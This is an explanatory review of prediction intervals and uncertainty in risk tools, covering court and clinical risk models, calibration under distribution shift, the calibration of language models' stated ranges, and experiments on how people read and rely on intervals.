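Lum and colleagues describe a judge whose defendant belongs to a group with an average risk of missing court of 35%. If everyone in the group has a risk close to 35%, the judge might be willing to detain them all. If instead a quarter have a risk below 20% and another quarter have a risk above 50%, and nobody can tell which is which, the average is the same, and a judge who cared only about the number of missed court dates would make the same decision. But a judge who thinks it wrong to jail someone with a risk below 20% may refuse to detain anyone in the group, because one detention in four would be of such a person. Better statistics will not settle how much weight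 to give those detentions, because that is, as Lum and colleagues say, a question of law and policy.

Judges have to decide with or without the tool, which weakens the case for abandoning it. A judge without the tool does not know each defendant's personal risk either, and has no interval showing that uncertainty. Lum and colleagues cite simulations in which courts that relied on risk scores could release more people than judges do without any rise in missed court dates or new arrests. A tool can therefore improve decisions on average even if it cannot tell most defendants apart. Lum and colleagues recommend telling judges, and the officials who decide whether to adopt a tool, that there is usually little confidence in the group assigned to a defendant.

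Disclosing uncertainty makes less sense when the court's rules turn small differences in score into different treatment. In New York City, for example, defendants whom one tool placed in its highest group were ineligible for supervised release. A warning about uncertainty doesn't help someone whom a rule excludes automatically. Lum and colleagues sketch an alternative in which the court acts only when the evidence is strong enough, such as a 95% probability that a person's risk exceeds 25%. But a stricter standard lets the court single out fewer people. Even if the required probability were only 90%, the court would flag almost no one as having a risk above 40%.

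In medicine, the usefulness of an interval depends largely on whether it crosses the point where the decision would change. The interval of 47.7% to 69.3% for the patient with a head injury is wide, but every value in it means a high risk. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* questions whether the tool could inform the decision at all if the interval ran from 8.1% to 89.1%, and suggests that doctor and patient may then agree not to use the model. The same interval can also matter to one patient and not to another. Suppose the estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval of 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with many other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests.

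The article also quotes a member of a patients' group for Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer, whose family had heard from a consultant that the patient had a "70% chance of survival". The member later wondered how reliable that figure was, and thought an interval might have led to a different choice of treatment, but accepted that some families would not want to know, particularly if only one treatment was available.

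The right response to a wide interval depends more on why it is wide than on how wide it is. If a model rests on 35 deaths, the hospital can stop using it until somebody fits a better one, which is preferable to using it and showing the interval. If the data are ample and people differ in ways that no record captures, waiting for a better model will not help. It is then sensible to keep the probability, say clearly that it describes people with similar records, and avoid rules that depend on fine distinctions between them. British guidance on heart disease has taken roughly this approach. According to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, it recommended considering statins for patients whose calculated ten-year risk was 10% or more, while stressing that the calculation was approximate for a specific patient and that doctors should also use their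 own judgement.

### When conditions change

All the guarantees so far depend on exchangeability, which fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. The first way this happens is that the mix of patients changes. Take the hospital whose intervals covered 93% of routine patients and 63% of complicated ones. If a nearby clinic starts treating the routine patients, so that complicated ones make up half of admissions instead of a tenth, coverage falls without any change in the model or in how anyone recovers:

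0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 63% = 78%

Calibrating prediction intervals by group protects their coverage when the mix of groups in a population changes. If the intervals have 90% coverage in each group, they also have 90% coverage in any mixture of those groups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* presents its group guarantee as a defence against such shifts for this reason. The protection lasts only as long as the distribution of cases within each group stays the same.

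Second, the relation between the record and the outcome can change. Suppose the model's errors at the hospital follow a bell curve, with 90% of them within 2.4 days, and the hospital then starts sending everyone home a day and a half earlier. The model still predicts stays of the old length, and the intervals are still 4.8 days wide, but their coverage falls to about 73%. Calibrating by group on the old data does not help, because the change affects both routine and complicated patients.

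Hullman and colleagues describe two ways to correct the intervals when the population has shifted. If the analysts know how it has shifted, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Otherwise they can adjust the margin as outcomes arrive, widening the intervals after a run of outcomes falls outside them and narrowing them after a run falls inside. A hospital could use this second method to predict length of stay, because it learns the outcome within days or weeks. A court that predicts reoffending over two years would be adjusting for conditions two years old. Even in the hospital, the correction comes too late for the patients whose outcomes fell outside their intervals and prompted it.

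Ranges around a probability can fail in the same way. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* reports a test, on new patients, of a model that predicts the risk of breast cancer returning within five years. For women with a predicted risk of 20%, the 95% interval for the actual rate was about 25% to 45%, which excludes the prediction. Resampling the original data would not have revealed this. Chance may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that wants to rely on such a model needs to check it on its own patients.

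### Intervals that language models state

People now also get intervals by asking language models how much something will cost or how many people will attend. The models readily give a range, but without any calibration step. Unless someone has checked how often a model's 90% ranges contain the true value, the "90%" is only another number the model produced. Two studies from 2026 checked this.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 numerical questions, such as how large the year's shortfall in silver supply would be. The questions came from news articles, and their answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% interval. None came close to 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4%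 and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had 61.5%.

The shortfall varied with the size of the true answer. When the answer was between 1 and 10, most of the models' intervals contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was over 100,000, most contained it less than 65% of the time, and several less than 50%. Coverage also fell from about 86% on questions that a model answered after one round of searching to 65% on those that took five, presumably because harder questions took more searching. All the models tended to give wider intervals where their estimates were less accurate, but they did not widen them enough.

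GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2% when the prompt gave no confidence level, seven points lower than when it specified 90%. Someone who casually asks for "a likely range" will therefore probably get a worse interval than they would expect from the headline figures. More reasoning usually improved coverage. Claude Opus 4.5 went from about 65% to 73% between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, but GPT-5.1 did best at the middle one.

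Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found much better coverage. Six models predicted the results of economic studies, mostly randomised trials, from the plans that researchers had registered in advance. For example, a model might predict how much a new pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who buy something. The sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, though the newest models answered only questions from papers that came out after their training data ended. The models gave 10th and 90th percentiles for each result, which form an 80% interval. For five of the models, coverage was between 74.7% and 82.9%, statistically indistinguishable from 80%. Only GPT-5.1, the oldest, fell clearly short, at 65.3%. Errors tended to be larger when intervals were wider, so the width of an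 interval helped to identify the results that were harder to predict.

Newer models explain only part of the difference between the studies. GPT-5.1 was tested in both and was about 15 points below its target each time. Claude Opus 4.6 was also tested in both. Its 90% intervals covered 73.6% of the news answers, 16 points too few, but it was among the five models that came within about five points of the target on the economic trials. The kind of question therefore matters a lot. Effects in economic trials are mostly small and fall within a fairly narrow range when expressed in standard deviations, whereas the answers to news questions can be anything from a fraction to many millions. Vivalt also had to leave out most of the questions drawn from the plans, because the papers did not report a matching result, and warns that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict.

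A model's good record on one kind of question is weak evidence that its intervals will be reliable on another. A company that uses a model for the same sort of forecast every week could collect the outcomes and apply a conformal correction, widening the stated intervals until nine in ten contained the answer. This would correct the average coverage but would not by itself fix the intervals for very large quantities. Calibrating those separately is difficult because nobody knows for certain which answers will be very large until the outcomes are known.

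## How people read prediction intervals

A prediction interval can have the right coverage and still mislead readers. Psychologists have studied this mostly with forecasts of temperature, rainfall and climate change, and a few researchers have used charts of scientific results. None of these experiments involved advice from an AI system. Some of the misreadings depend on what people expect from a weather forecast, so they may take other forms in a hospital or a court.

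### Weather forecasts with and without a range

In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) ran three experiments in which people estimated temperatures and made precautionary decisions, such as whether to issue a freeze warning. Some participants saw a single value for the daytime high or the night-time low. Others also saw a range that should contain the actual temperature with 80% probability. Those who saw the range identified unreliable forecasts better, made more decisive choices, and expected a narrower range of outcomes.

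Joslyn and Savelli (2021) explain in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* that they asked participants for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them. Participants who saw only a single-value forecast gave a wider range than those whose forecasts included the uncertainty, so the single-value group had evidently added uncertainty of their own. Earlier work by the same two researchers found that people expect some error in single-value weather forecasts, and correctly expect larger errors for days further ahead.

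The forecasting textbook's chapter on business planning claimed the opposite, that planners who get no interval usually underestimate the uncertainty. Experience may explain the difference. Most people have seen many weather forecasts go wrong, but someone who has just started using a hospital's prediction tool hasn't seen many of its predictions fail, and could overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty.

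A narrower range of expectations is also not necessarily better. The temperature should fall outside an 80% interval on one day in five, so a value slightly beyond its ends should not be surprising. The result on unreliable forecasts is more persuasive, because a single-value forecast doesn't show how reliable it is.

A large share of psychology experiments use undergraduates, who may be unusually good at reading numbers. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) found in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* that the advantage of intervals over single values extended to a much wider group of users and did not depend on education. According to Joslyn and Savelli, people with no more than a high school education benefited as much from seeing uncertainty expressed in numbers as college graduates did.

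Numeracy (skill with numbers) seems to matter more than education. In three studies for a doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016), participants decided whether to spend a limited budget on salting roads against ice. The forecasts gave a probability of freezing, not an interval. More numerate people made better decisions with these forecasts in all three studies, although the probabilities did not seriously harm any group. When Grounds removed the other predictors from the analysis, more numerate people made better decisions whichever kind of forecast they saw. Part of their advantage may therefore come from how they approach such decisions rather than how they read forecasts.

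### Using a range without being able to define it

In a 2009 study by Joslyn and colleagues, which Joslyn and Savelli describe, most participants failed to explain accurately what a prediction interval is when asked an open question. People also misunderstand the chance of rain, which is far more familiar. When Fleischhut and colleagues (2020) asked people in Germany what a 30% chance of rain means, most chose one of two wrong answers: that it would rain in 30% of the area, or for 30% of the time.

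People with the same gaps in their knowledge can still use such numbers sensibly. The participants who saw intervals in 2013 made better decisions about freeze warnings, apparently by checking whether the freezing point was inside the range. In an experiment Patt published in 2001, Zimbabwean farmers with little or no formal training in mathematics chose crops and then spun a wheel that represented the chances of a wet or a dry year. Their choices became steadily more profitable.

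Greis and colleagues (2018) showed people conflicting readings from several sensors. People who saw only point estimates tended to take a simple average, while those who also saw the uncertainty gave more weight to the more reliable sensors. Charts of the whole distribution led to better weighting than confidence intervals did.

Joslyn and Savelli call this practical rather than theoretical understanding. Testing hospital staff on the definition of a 90% interval would therefore reveal little about whether they could use one. The bed manager needs to know that a narrow range makes it safer to plan for six days and that a twelve-day stay would be unusual, and she can know both without being able to explain coverage.

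Practical understanding has limits, though, because someone who cannot say what the 90% refers to is unlikely to notice that it is an average over all patients. Some misreadings also affect the decision directly.

### Taking the ends for the day's high and low

The most serious misreading, which Savelli and Joslyn discovered by accident, was to take the interval for the range of temperatures between day and night. They drew the 80% interval as a bracket with the best forecast in the middle, beside a prominent key that defined each number. When they asked for the most likely daytime high and night-time low, many people gave the top of the bracket as the high and the bottom as the low. In all, 36% misread the bracket as the day-to-night range.

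Suppose the best forecast for the night-time low is 35°F, with an 80% interval from 31 to 39. Someone who mistakes the lower bound for the forecast thinks the low will be 31, below freezing, and issues a warning. She would have been better off seeing only the single forecast of 35, because she has overlooked the uncertainty and also replaced the best forecast with a much worse one.

The researchers call this the deterministic construal error, which means reading a display of uncertainty as a definite statement about something else. They first blamed their drawing and tried several changes:

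- They used broken lines for the bracket, or a bar with blurred ends, as experts on visualization recommend.
- They turned the bracket round so that people would read the best forecast first.
- They moved the key inside the forecast.
- They added a line that connected the actual forecasts for the daytime high and the night-time low.
- They replaced the ends with a plus-or-minus figure, so that the best forecast was the only temperature on display.

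People kept making the error in all these versions. Some made it even with the plus-or-minus figure, where they had to add or subtract to reach the wrong answer. The error almost disappeared only when the researchers dropped the graphic and gave the same information as text, with 94% of people identifying the high and the low correctly. People made decisions that were as good with the text as with the graphic.

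Joslyn and Savelli think the error comes from a general preference for the easier interpretation. It takes less effort to consider one outcome than many, and people may settle on the simpler reading before they are aware of an alternative. Weather websites often show the day's high and low together, so participants were already used to reading two temperatures that way. A picture may make the error more likely by seeming so concrete and self-explanatory that people don't read the key.

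The plus-or-minus version doesn't quite fit this account, because it had almost no graphic. The text may have worked because it explained the numbers where people read them, not simply because it had no graphic. This matters for algorithms because "6 ± 2.4 days" is the most natural way to print the result of split conformal prediction. A sentence such as "there is a 90% chance that the stay will be between 3.6 and 8.4 days" is longer but probably safer, although it implies slightly more about the individual patient than the method guarantees.

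Professionals make similar mistakes with other displays. Wilson and colleagues (2019) showed weather forecasters a map in which deeper colour meant a higher probability of rain, and a third of them thought it meant more rain. The cone on hurricane maps widens because the storm's path is less certain further ahead, but emergency managers have misread it as showing the storm growing.

Practice with the bracket helped more than explanation did. In one experiment from 2013, people made the error less often after their first forecast. In a second experiment, the researchers read the key aloud to everyone at the start, which made no difference. Someone who uses a hospital's tool every day might therefore soon stop misreading it, but a patient or a house buyer, who may see only one interval, would not get that practice.

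Readers also make this error only if the two numbers have a plausible wrong meaning. A house buyer might take the ends of a valuation range for the seller's lowest acceptable price and the asking price. A similar misreading is harder to think of for a range showing the length of a hospital stay. Most studies of uncertainty displays could not have detected such errors, because the researchers told participants beforehand that the display showed uncertainty. As a remedy, Joslyn and Savelli propose asking new users what the display means before explaining anything, which takes little effort.

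### Which values in the range seem most likely

The two ends of a prediction interval don't show which values inside it are more likely, so even someone who knows that the interval is about uncertainty has to guess. *At Home on the Range* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) examined these guesses in three studies. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants saw a range and chose one of three descriptions: all values equally likely, central values more likely, or extreme values more likely.

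Without further clues, people divided fairly evenly between thinking all values in the range equally likely and thinking the middle values most likely, and a few thought the extremes most likely. More numerate people more often favored the middle values. Adding a best estimate to the range made a roughly bell-shaped reading more common, and simple graphics made people's readings more alike. Readings differed little between ranges for quantities, such as temperatures, and ranges for probabilities, so the finding may also apply to the ranges that some tools put around a risk score. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) cites this work for the statement that people often seem to think all values in an interval equally likely. Many people did, but about as many thought the middle values most likely.

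The flat reading affects some decisions more than others. If the errors follow a bell curve, the patient with a predicted stay of 6 days and a 90% interval of 3.6 to 8.4 days has a 51% chance of leaving within a day of the prediction. A manager who spreads the 90% evenly over the interval would put that chance at 38%, and so would trust the best guess less than she should. The flat reading would hardly affect the factory planner who wants the two-thirds quantile of demand. With an 80% interval of 74 to 126 units, she would make 111 units instead of 109.

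The probability stated with an interval affects the distribution people infer from it. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) gave 200 psychology students the average annual rainfall in invented towns, along with a prediction interval. For example, a town might average 30 inches, with a 95% chance that a year's rainfall is within 12 inches of that. The intervals had four probability levels, from 60% to 95%, all implying the same bell curve. For each interval, the students quickly estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. Rinne and Mazzocco excluded six students, mainly for incoherent answers, such as rating a narrow range at least as likely as a wider one that contained it.

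People read 95% intervals as flat distributions, or as bell curves that were too spread out, more often than they did intervals at moderate levels such as 75%. Rinne and Mazzocco propose that people reduce the probability in proportion to the width, so an interval half as wide as the 95% interval seems to have half the probability. But the outer parts of a wide interval contain few outcomes, so the true probability falls much more slowly at first as the interval narrows. The figures below show what exact proportional scaling would give. A 75% interval for the same town would extend about 7 inches either way.

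| Distance from the average | Correct for a bell curve | Scaled down from the 95% interval | Scaled down from the 75% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 inches | 38% | 24% | 32% |
| Within 6 inches | 68% | 48% | 64% |

The same mental shortcut therefore does much less harm when the interval is narrower. If the user cares about outcomes near the best estimate, this is a reason to show a 50% or 75% interval, perhaps alongside the usual 90% or 95% one.

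The findings on numeracy conflict. In the rainfall experiment, highly numerate students made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to the flat reading, whereas in the studies by Dieckmann and colleagues numerate people tended towards the bell curve. The difference in tasks may explain this. Someone quick with numbers might scale in proportion when given 15 or 20 seconds to produce a percentage, but still pick the bell curve if offered a choice of shapes.

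In later studies by the same team, participants' motivations and worldviews also influenced which values in the range they thought likely, even after the researchers accounted for numeracy. A graph showing the correct shape of the distribution reduced this effect. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an older study by Johnson and Slovic, who told members of the American public that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give cancer to 1 person in a million, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10. About half the respondents thought the highest figure was correct, even though the message included a best estimate. This is a much larger error than treating every value in the range as equally likely.

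Another remedy is to show a sample of possible outcomes. In *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions*, people substantially overestimated probabilities when charts summarised the forecasts, and their estimates were least biased overall when charts drew each forecast as a separate line. On hurricane maps, however, Padilla and colleagues (2019) found that people expected more damage when one of the lines happened to cross their location, although the lines were only a random selection of possible paths.

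### When the outcome falls just outside

The ends of a prediction interval depend partly on the confidence level the forecaster chooses. Choosing 95% instead of 90% widens the interval, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the case. Readers nevertheless treat the ends as a line between right and wrong predictions, which Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) call the boundary effect. In Teigen's summary of the results, people typically judged any outcome within the range, including one exactly at the end, to have been correctly predicted, but they judged outcomes just outside it to be much less accurately predicted. They counted outcomes at the ends as accurate whatever confidence level the forecaster had given.

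By this standard, an interval of 3.6 to 8.4 days was right for a patient who stayed 8.4 days and wrong for one who stayed 8.6, though the two stays are practically the same. A 90% interval should miss one patient in ten, so a manager who treats every miss as a failure will blame a system that is working as intended. The interval score is a fairer measure because it penalizes each miss in proportion to its distance from the interval. The boundary effect also gives suppliers a reason to show very wide ranges, which seem less informative when the forecast is issued but look better afterwards because more outcomes fall inside them.

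### Wide ranges that seem less certain

A wide range can mean more certainty or less, depending on what the certainty is about. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) tested which meaning comes more naturally to people. In five experiments, 923 participants, mostly American online workers but also students in Britain, compared predictions from two fictional teams of climate scientists. For example, one team predicted a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. One experiment added a third, very narrow range. Some participants were asked which prediction "conveys more uncertainty" or certainty, and others were asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct.

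The second question has a logical answer. The wide range contains the narrow one, so no outcome could make the narrow prediction right and the wide one wrong. Yet only about 40% of the answers favoured the wide range, while 25% favoured the narrow one and most of the rest treated the two as equal. When asked what the prediction conveyed, people largely agreed that the wide range conveyed more uncertainty.

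Løhre and colleagues explain this by two kinds of certainty. One is the chance that the statement will prove true, which increases with the width of the range. The other is how much the speaker seems to know, and a speaker who knows more can usually give a narrower range. Participants also found the narrow ranges easier to process and thought they reflected more expertise. In a sixth experiment, the researchers explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo, who rated how intuitive, natural, appealing, logical and complicated each was on scales from 1 to 7. The students preferred the idea that wide ranges mean uncertainty, but only by an average of 0.42 points. More numerate students found both ideas more intuitive.

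A wide range can be a sign of knowledge. In Teigen's example, someone who gives a wide range of ticket prices for a flight may know the market well, while someone who gives an equally wide range for the distance to the destination doesn't know the distance. This is close to the difference between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. But in the climate experiments, participants who were told that the figures described temperature rise "in different countries", and so had a reason to vary, judged the ranges much as the others did.

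People who take a wide interval as a sign of uncertainty are mostly right when the interval comes from an algorithm. The climate teams attached no probabilities to their ranges, so the wide one was more likely to be right. A hospital system instead gives every patient an interval at the same level, say 90%. If one patient gets 5 to 7 days and another gets 2 to 14, the two intervals are meant to be equally likely to contain the outcome. The second is wider because the system is less able to predict that patient's stay.

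The intuition fails when the confidence level changes. If the manager switches the display from 80% to 95% intervals, every range becomes wider, but no patient has become harder to predict. People often don't connect the level with the width. In a study by Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), software developers estimated how long their tasks would take, and their ranges were equally wide whether the researchers asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence.

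Stating the probability helps people interpret a range. According to Løhre and colleagues, most people in a 2018 study said that a wide range with a 90% probability was more certain than a narrow range with a 50% probability. They also suggest giving both a narrow and a wide interval, though this makes the message more complicated. Advice with a wide range may seem less certain to people without making them rely on it less.

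### Taking the average for the individual

The misreadings described so far involve prediction intervals. Readers also see confidence intervals, which look the same on a chart but show only how precise an estimate of an average is. Suppose 400 people follow a new exercise programme and 400 do not, and both groups then take a fitness test on which individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The exercise group averages 53 and the other group averages 50.

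| | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 52 to 54 | 49 to 51 |
| 95% prediction interval for one person | 33 to 73 | 30 to 70 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the programme will beat a randomly chosen person from the other group only 58% of the time. A reader who mistakes the confidence intervals for the spread of individual scores will think that practically everyone on the programme beats everyone in the other group.

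Ordinary readers make errors in this direction. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, compared 95% confidence intervals with 95% prediction intervals in two experiments. In the first, people who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw prediction intervals.

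The second experiment tested other ways to draw the chart. Keeping the confidence intervals but rescaling the axis, which shrinks the apparent gap between the groups, reduced the errors. Prediction intervals reduced them further, as did animated charts that show one possible outcome after another in quick succession. Showing only the uncertainty about the average also made people underestimate how much individual outcomes vary, which is a serious misunderstanding for anyone deciding about one person.

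Training in statistics does not remove the problem. In three preregistered experiments reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) showed medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty the same findings on charts with different kinds of uncertainty. Participants who saw only the uncertainty about the average tended to overestimate the effects, while those who also saw the variation in individual outcomes judged them more accurately. A doctor could make the same mistake with a narrow range beside an algorithm's prediction if the range is for the average of similar patients. The three-quarter-day intervals that contained only 14% of actual hospital stays were ranges of this kind.

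Showing both ranges has an advantage over showing only one. In the fitness example, the prediction intervals overlap so much that a reader might conclude the programme does nothing. The confidence intervals show that the three-point difference between the averages is very unlikely to be chance. A health service deciding whether to fund the programme needs that information, and someone deciding whether to join needs to know how widely the results vary.

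## Whether people rely less on advice with wide intervals

People can consider advice with a wide interval less certain and still follow it. Psychologists use judge-advisor experiments to measure how much people follow advice. Participants estimate a quantity, see the advice, and then give a revised estimate.

### How much weight advice deserves

The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person covers:

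weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the bed manager expects a patient to stay 10 days and the system predicts 6. If she revises her estimate to 7 days, she has moved three of the four days toward the prediction, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

The best weight depends on how large her errors usually are compared with the system's. If she puts weight w on the advice, the error of her revised estimate is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the system's. If the two errors are independent, and neither she nor the system tends to guess too high or too low, the average squared error of the revised estimate is:

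(1 − w)² × her variance + w² × the advice's variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation of the errors. The weight that makes this expression smallest is:

best weight = her variance / (her variance + the advice's variance)

For someone whose own errors have a standard deviation of 20, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation of the advice's errors | Best weight | Standard deviation of the revised estimate's errors |
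|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 17.9 |

Giving a little weight to even the least accurate advice in the table lowers the standard deviation from 20 to 17.9. But someone who still gave it a weight of 0.8 would have a standard deviation of 32, which is worse than ignoring the advice. Intervals help a user tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends about 16 either side of the prediction when the standard deviation is 10, and about 66 when it is 40.

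A wide interval is not always a reason to rely less on the advice, because the user's own estimate may be even further off. The cause of the width also matters. Suppose the outcome varies unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 30, on top of the errors in the first row of the table. The interval becomes about three times as wide, but the best weight is still 0.8, because this data uncertainty adds the same error to the manager's estimate as to the system's and cancels out of the comparison. Knowledge uncertainty is a reason to lower the weight, because it affects the system's estimate and not hers. Data uncertainty is a reason only if the user can foresee some of the variation that the model treats as chance.

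The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the manager first says 6.5 days, sees a prediction of 6 and revises to 5, her weight of advice is 3. Researchers therefore drop or cap extreme values, or fit one weight to many decisions at once, and the choice affects the result. In an experiment with 69 participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the fitted weight on a human expert's forecasts was 0.55. When the researchers instead used individual ratios, dropping cases with the smallest gaps and capping the remaining ratios at 0 and 1, the weight was 0.44. It is therefore safer to compare weights within one experiment than between experiments.

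Some evidence suggests that people adjust the weight they give advice in the direction the formula recommends. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants used photographs and an AI system's recommendations to judge how likely people were to be over 21. Those who believed the system was 10 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more weight, and those who were 10 points more confident in their own judgement gave it about 0.03 less. These are correlations, and they concern beliefs about the system's general accuracy, not intervals for individual cases.

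### House prices with narrow and wide intervals

The most direct test of interval width is in *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments on estimating house prices. Each had 80 participants, all US residents recruited online.

In the first experiment, each person estimated the prices of 12 houses from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the median household income in the area. After each estimate, the participant saw an interval from a simulated AI system and could revise the estimate. The uncertainty ranged from 3% to 90%. For a house valued at $100,000, an uncertainty of 3% gave an interval of $97,000 to $103,000, so 90% would give $10,000 to $190,000. Half the participants had learned in a tutorial that the uncertainty was data uncertainty, and the other half that it was knowledge uncertainty.

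Reliance fell as the intervals widened. It was also much lower when the first estimate was already inside the interval. The coefficients of the fitted model imply these average weights:

| Uncertainty | First estimate outside, data uncertainty | First estimate outside, knowledge uncertainty | First estimate inside, data uncertainty | First estimate inside, knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
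| 10% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Among people whose first estimate was inside the interval, its width made little difference to reliance. But a wider interval is more likely to contain the first estimate, so widening it also moves some people into this group (the right half of the table). The overall decline in reliance combines this shift with the effect of width within the groups.

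The label given to the uncertainty did not significantly affect reliance. Reliance seemed to fall faster when participants thought the system lacked knowledge, but this could have been chance (p = 0.08). Holstein and colleagues still present the steeper decline as a finding in their conclusion. With 40 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish such a difference or rule out a large one.

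In the second experiment, 80 other people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. Everyone saw an interval for the total uncertainty. Half also saw separate ratings of the data uncertainty and the knowledge uncertainty, each on a four-step scale from very low to very high. The average weight was 0.48 for people who saw only the interval and 0.45 for those who also saw the ratings. The difference was not significant.

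People who saw both uncertainty ratings relied less on the advice as either one rose. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. The median weight when both were very high was zero, so at least half of the responses ignored the advice. Reliance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of uncertainty at any level. An exploratory analysis found that people rejected advice outright more often when they could see that one component was high, although the result for knowledge uncertainty just missed the usual threshold for significance.

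Participants were probably wrong to respond similarly to both kinds of uncertainty. In the second experiment, Holstein and colleagues made the errors in the AI estimates grow with the knowledge uncertainty but not with the data uncertainty. Participants who moved less toward the AI estimates because of high data uncertainty were discounting estimates that were, on average, no less accurate. If professionals do the same, a hospital system's advice will have less influence on decisions about the patients whose stays vary most, even where nobody could predict those stays any better.

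### Following an interval without moving to its middle

Participants in these experiments saw a range without its midpoint, but Holstein and colleagues used the midpoint as the advice when they calculated the weight. They acknowledge that the result measures reliance on the centre of the interval. Someone can accept an interval completely without moving their estimate to its centre.

Take a participant who first guesses $250,000 and always moves just far enough to be inside the interval:

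| Interval | Midpoint | Revised estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 to $420,000 | $400,000 | $380,000 | 0.87 |
| $300,000 to $500,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | 0.33 |
| $200,000 to $600,000 | $400,000 | $250,000 | 0 |

Her weight of advice falls from 0.87 to 0, although she trusts the interval fully every time. Some of the decline in the experiments may have come from people like her. The data on first estimates that fell inside the interval fit this explanation, because many people evidently saw little reason to change their estimate when the AI system's range already included it.

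Whether they should have moved depends on whether some values inside the interval are more likely than others. If all are equally likely, a guess near one end is as good as one in the middle. If the errors follow a bell curve, values near the middle are more likely, and the best weight to give the advice is the same whether the first estimate is inside the interval or outside it. In earlier experiments, people who saw a range without a best estimate divided fairly evenly between these two readings. A display such as "6 days, 90% interval 3.6 to 8.4 days" might produce a smaller decline because it gives the user a definite number to move towards.

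The simulated advice was also unusual. In the first experiment, the researchers shifted each midpoint away from the true price, in a random direction, by three quarters of the stated uncertainty. If they measured the interval and the shift on the same scale, the true price was always inside the interval, three quarters of the way from the middle to one end. Real intervals sometimes exclude the true price, and their midpoints are sometimes almost exactly right. Many of the simulated intervals were also far wider than most commercial ones. HouseCanary's example of a valuation range extended 12% either side. According to the fitted model, raising the uncertainty from zero to 12% lowers the weight on the advice by only 0.04 to 0.06 when a participant's first estimate is outside the interval.

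Holstein and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or could not answer questions about the tutorial after a second attempt. This strengthens the finding that participants did not respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty, because those who remained had just shown that they understood them. But it also makes the decline in reliance harder to generalise, since house buyers or busy ward staff who have had no tutorial may pay less attention to the width of the interval.

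### Distributions, bands and sample forecasts

McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, varied the shape as well as the spread of the uncertainty. They asked 95 people, mainly students and researchers, to estimate monthly rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. One group saw only the prediction. The other four groups each also saw a chart of the probabilities around it: a narrow bell curve (standard deviation $80), a wide bell curve ($250), a lopsided curve, or a curve with two separate peaks.

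Participants who saw the narrow bell curve gave final estimates closest to the model's prediction, and even those who saw the wide or two-peaked curve ended up at least as close to it as those who saw only the prediction. This is odd for the two-peaked curve, because the prediction was the average, which fell between the peaks, where there was little probability. People may have moved towards the marked number without paying much attention to the curve's shape.

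McGrath and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion that showing uncertainty can be an effective tool for persuading people to agree with a model. The groups did not differ significantly in final agreement (p = 0.07) or in how far people moved their estimates. The incentives also favoured agreement. Because the seven apartments that counted were hypothetical, the researchers treated the model's predictions as the true rents and paid a $30 bonus to the three people whose estimates were closest to them. Participants who guessed this had a financial reason to copy the model, however wide the curve.

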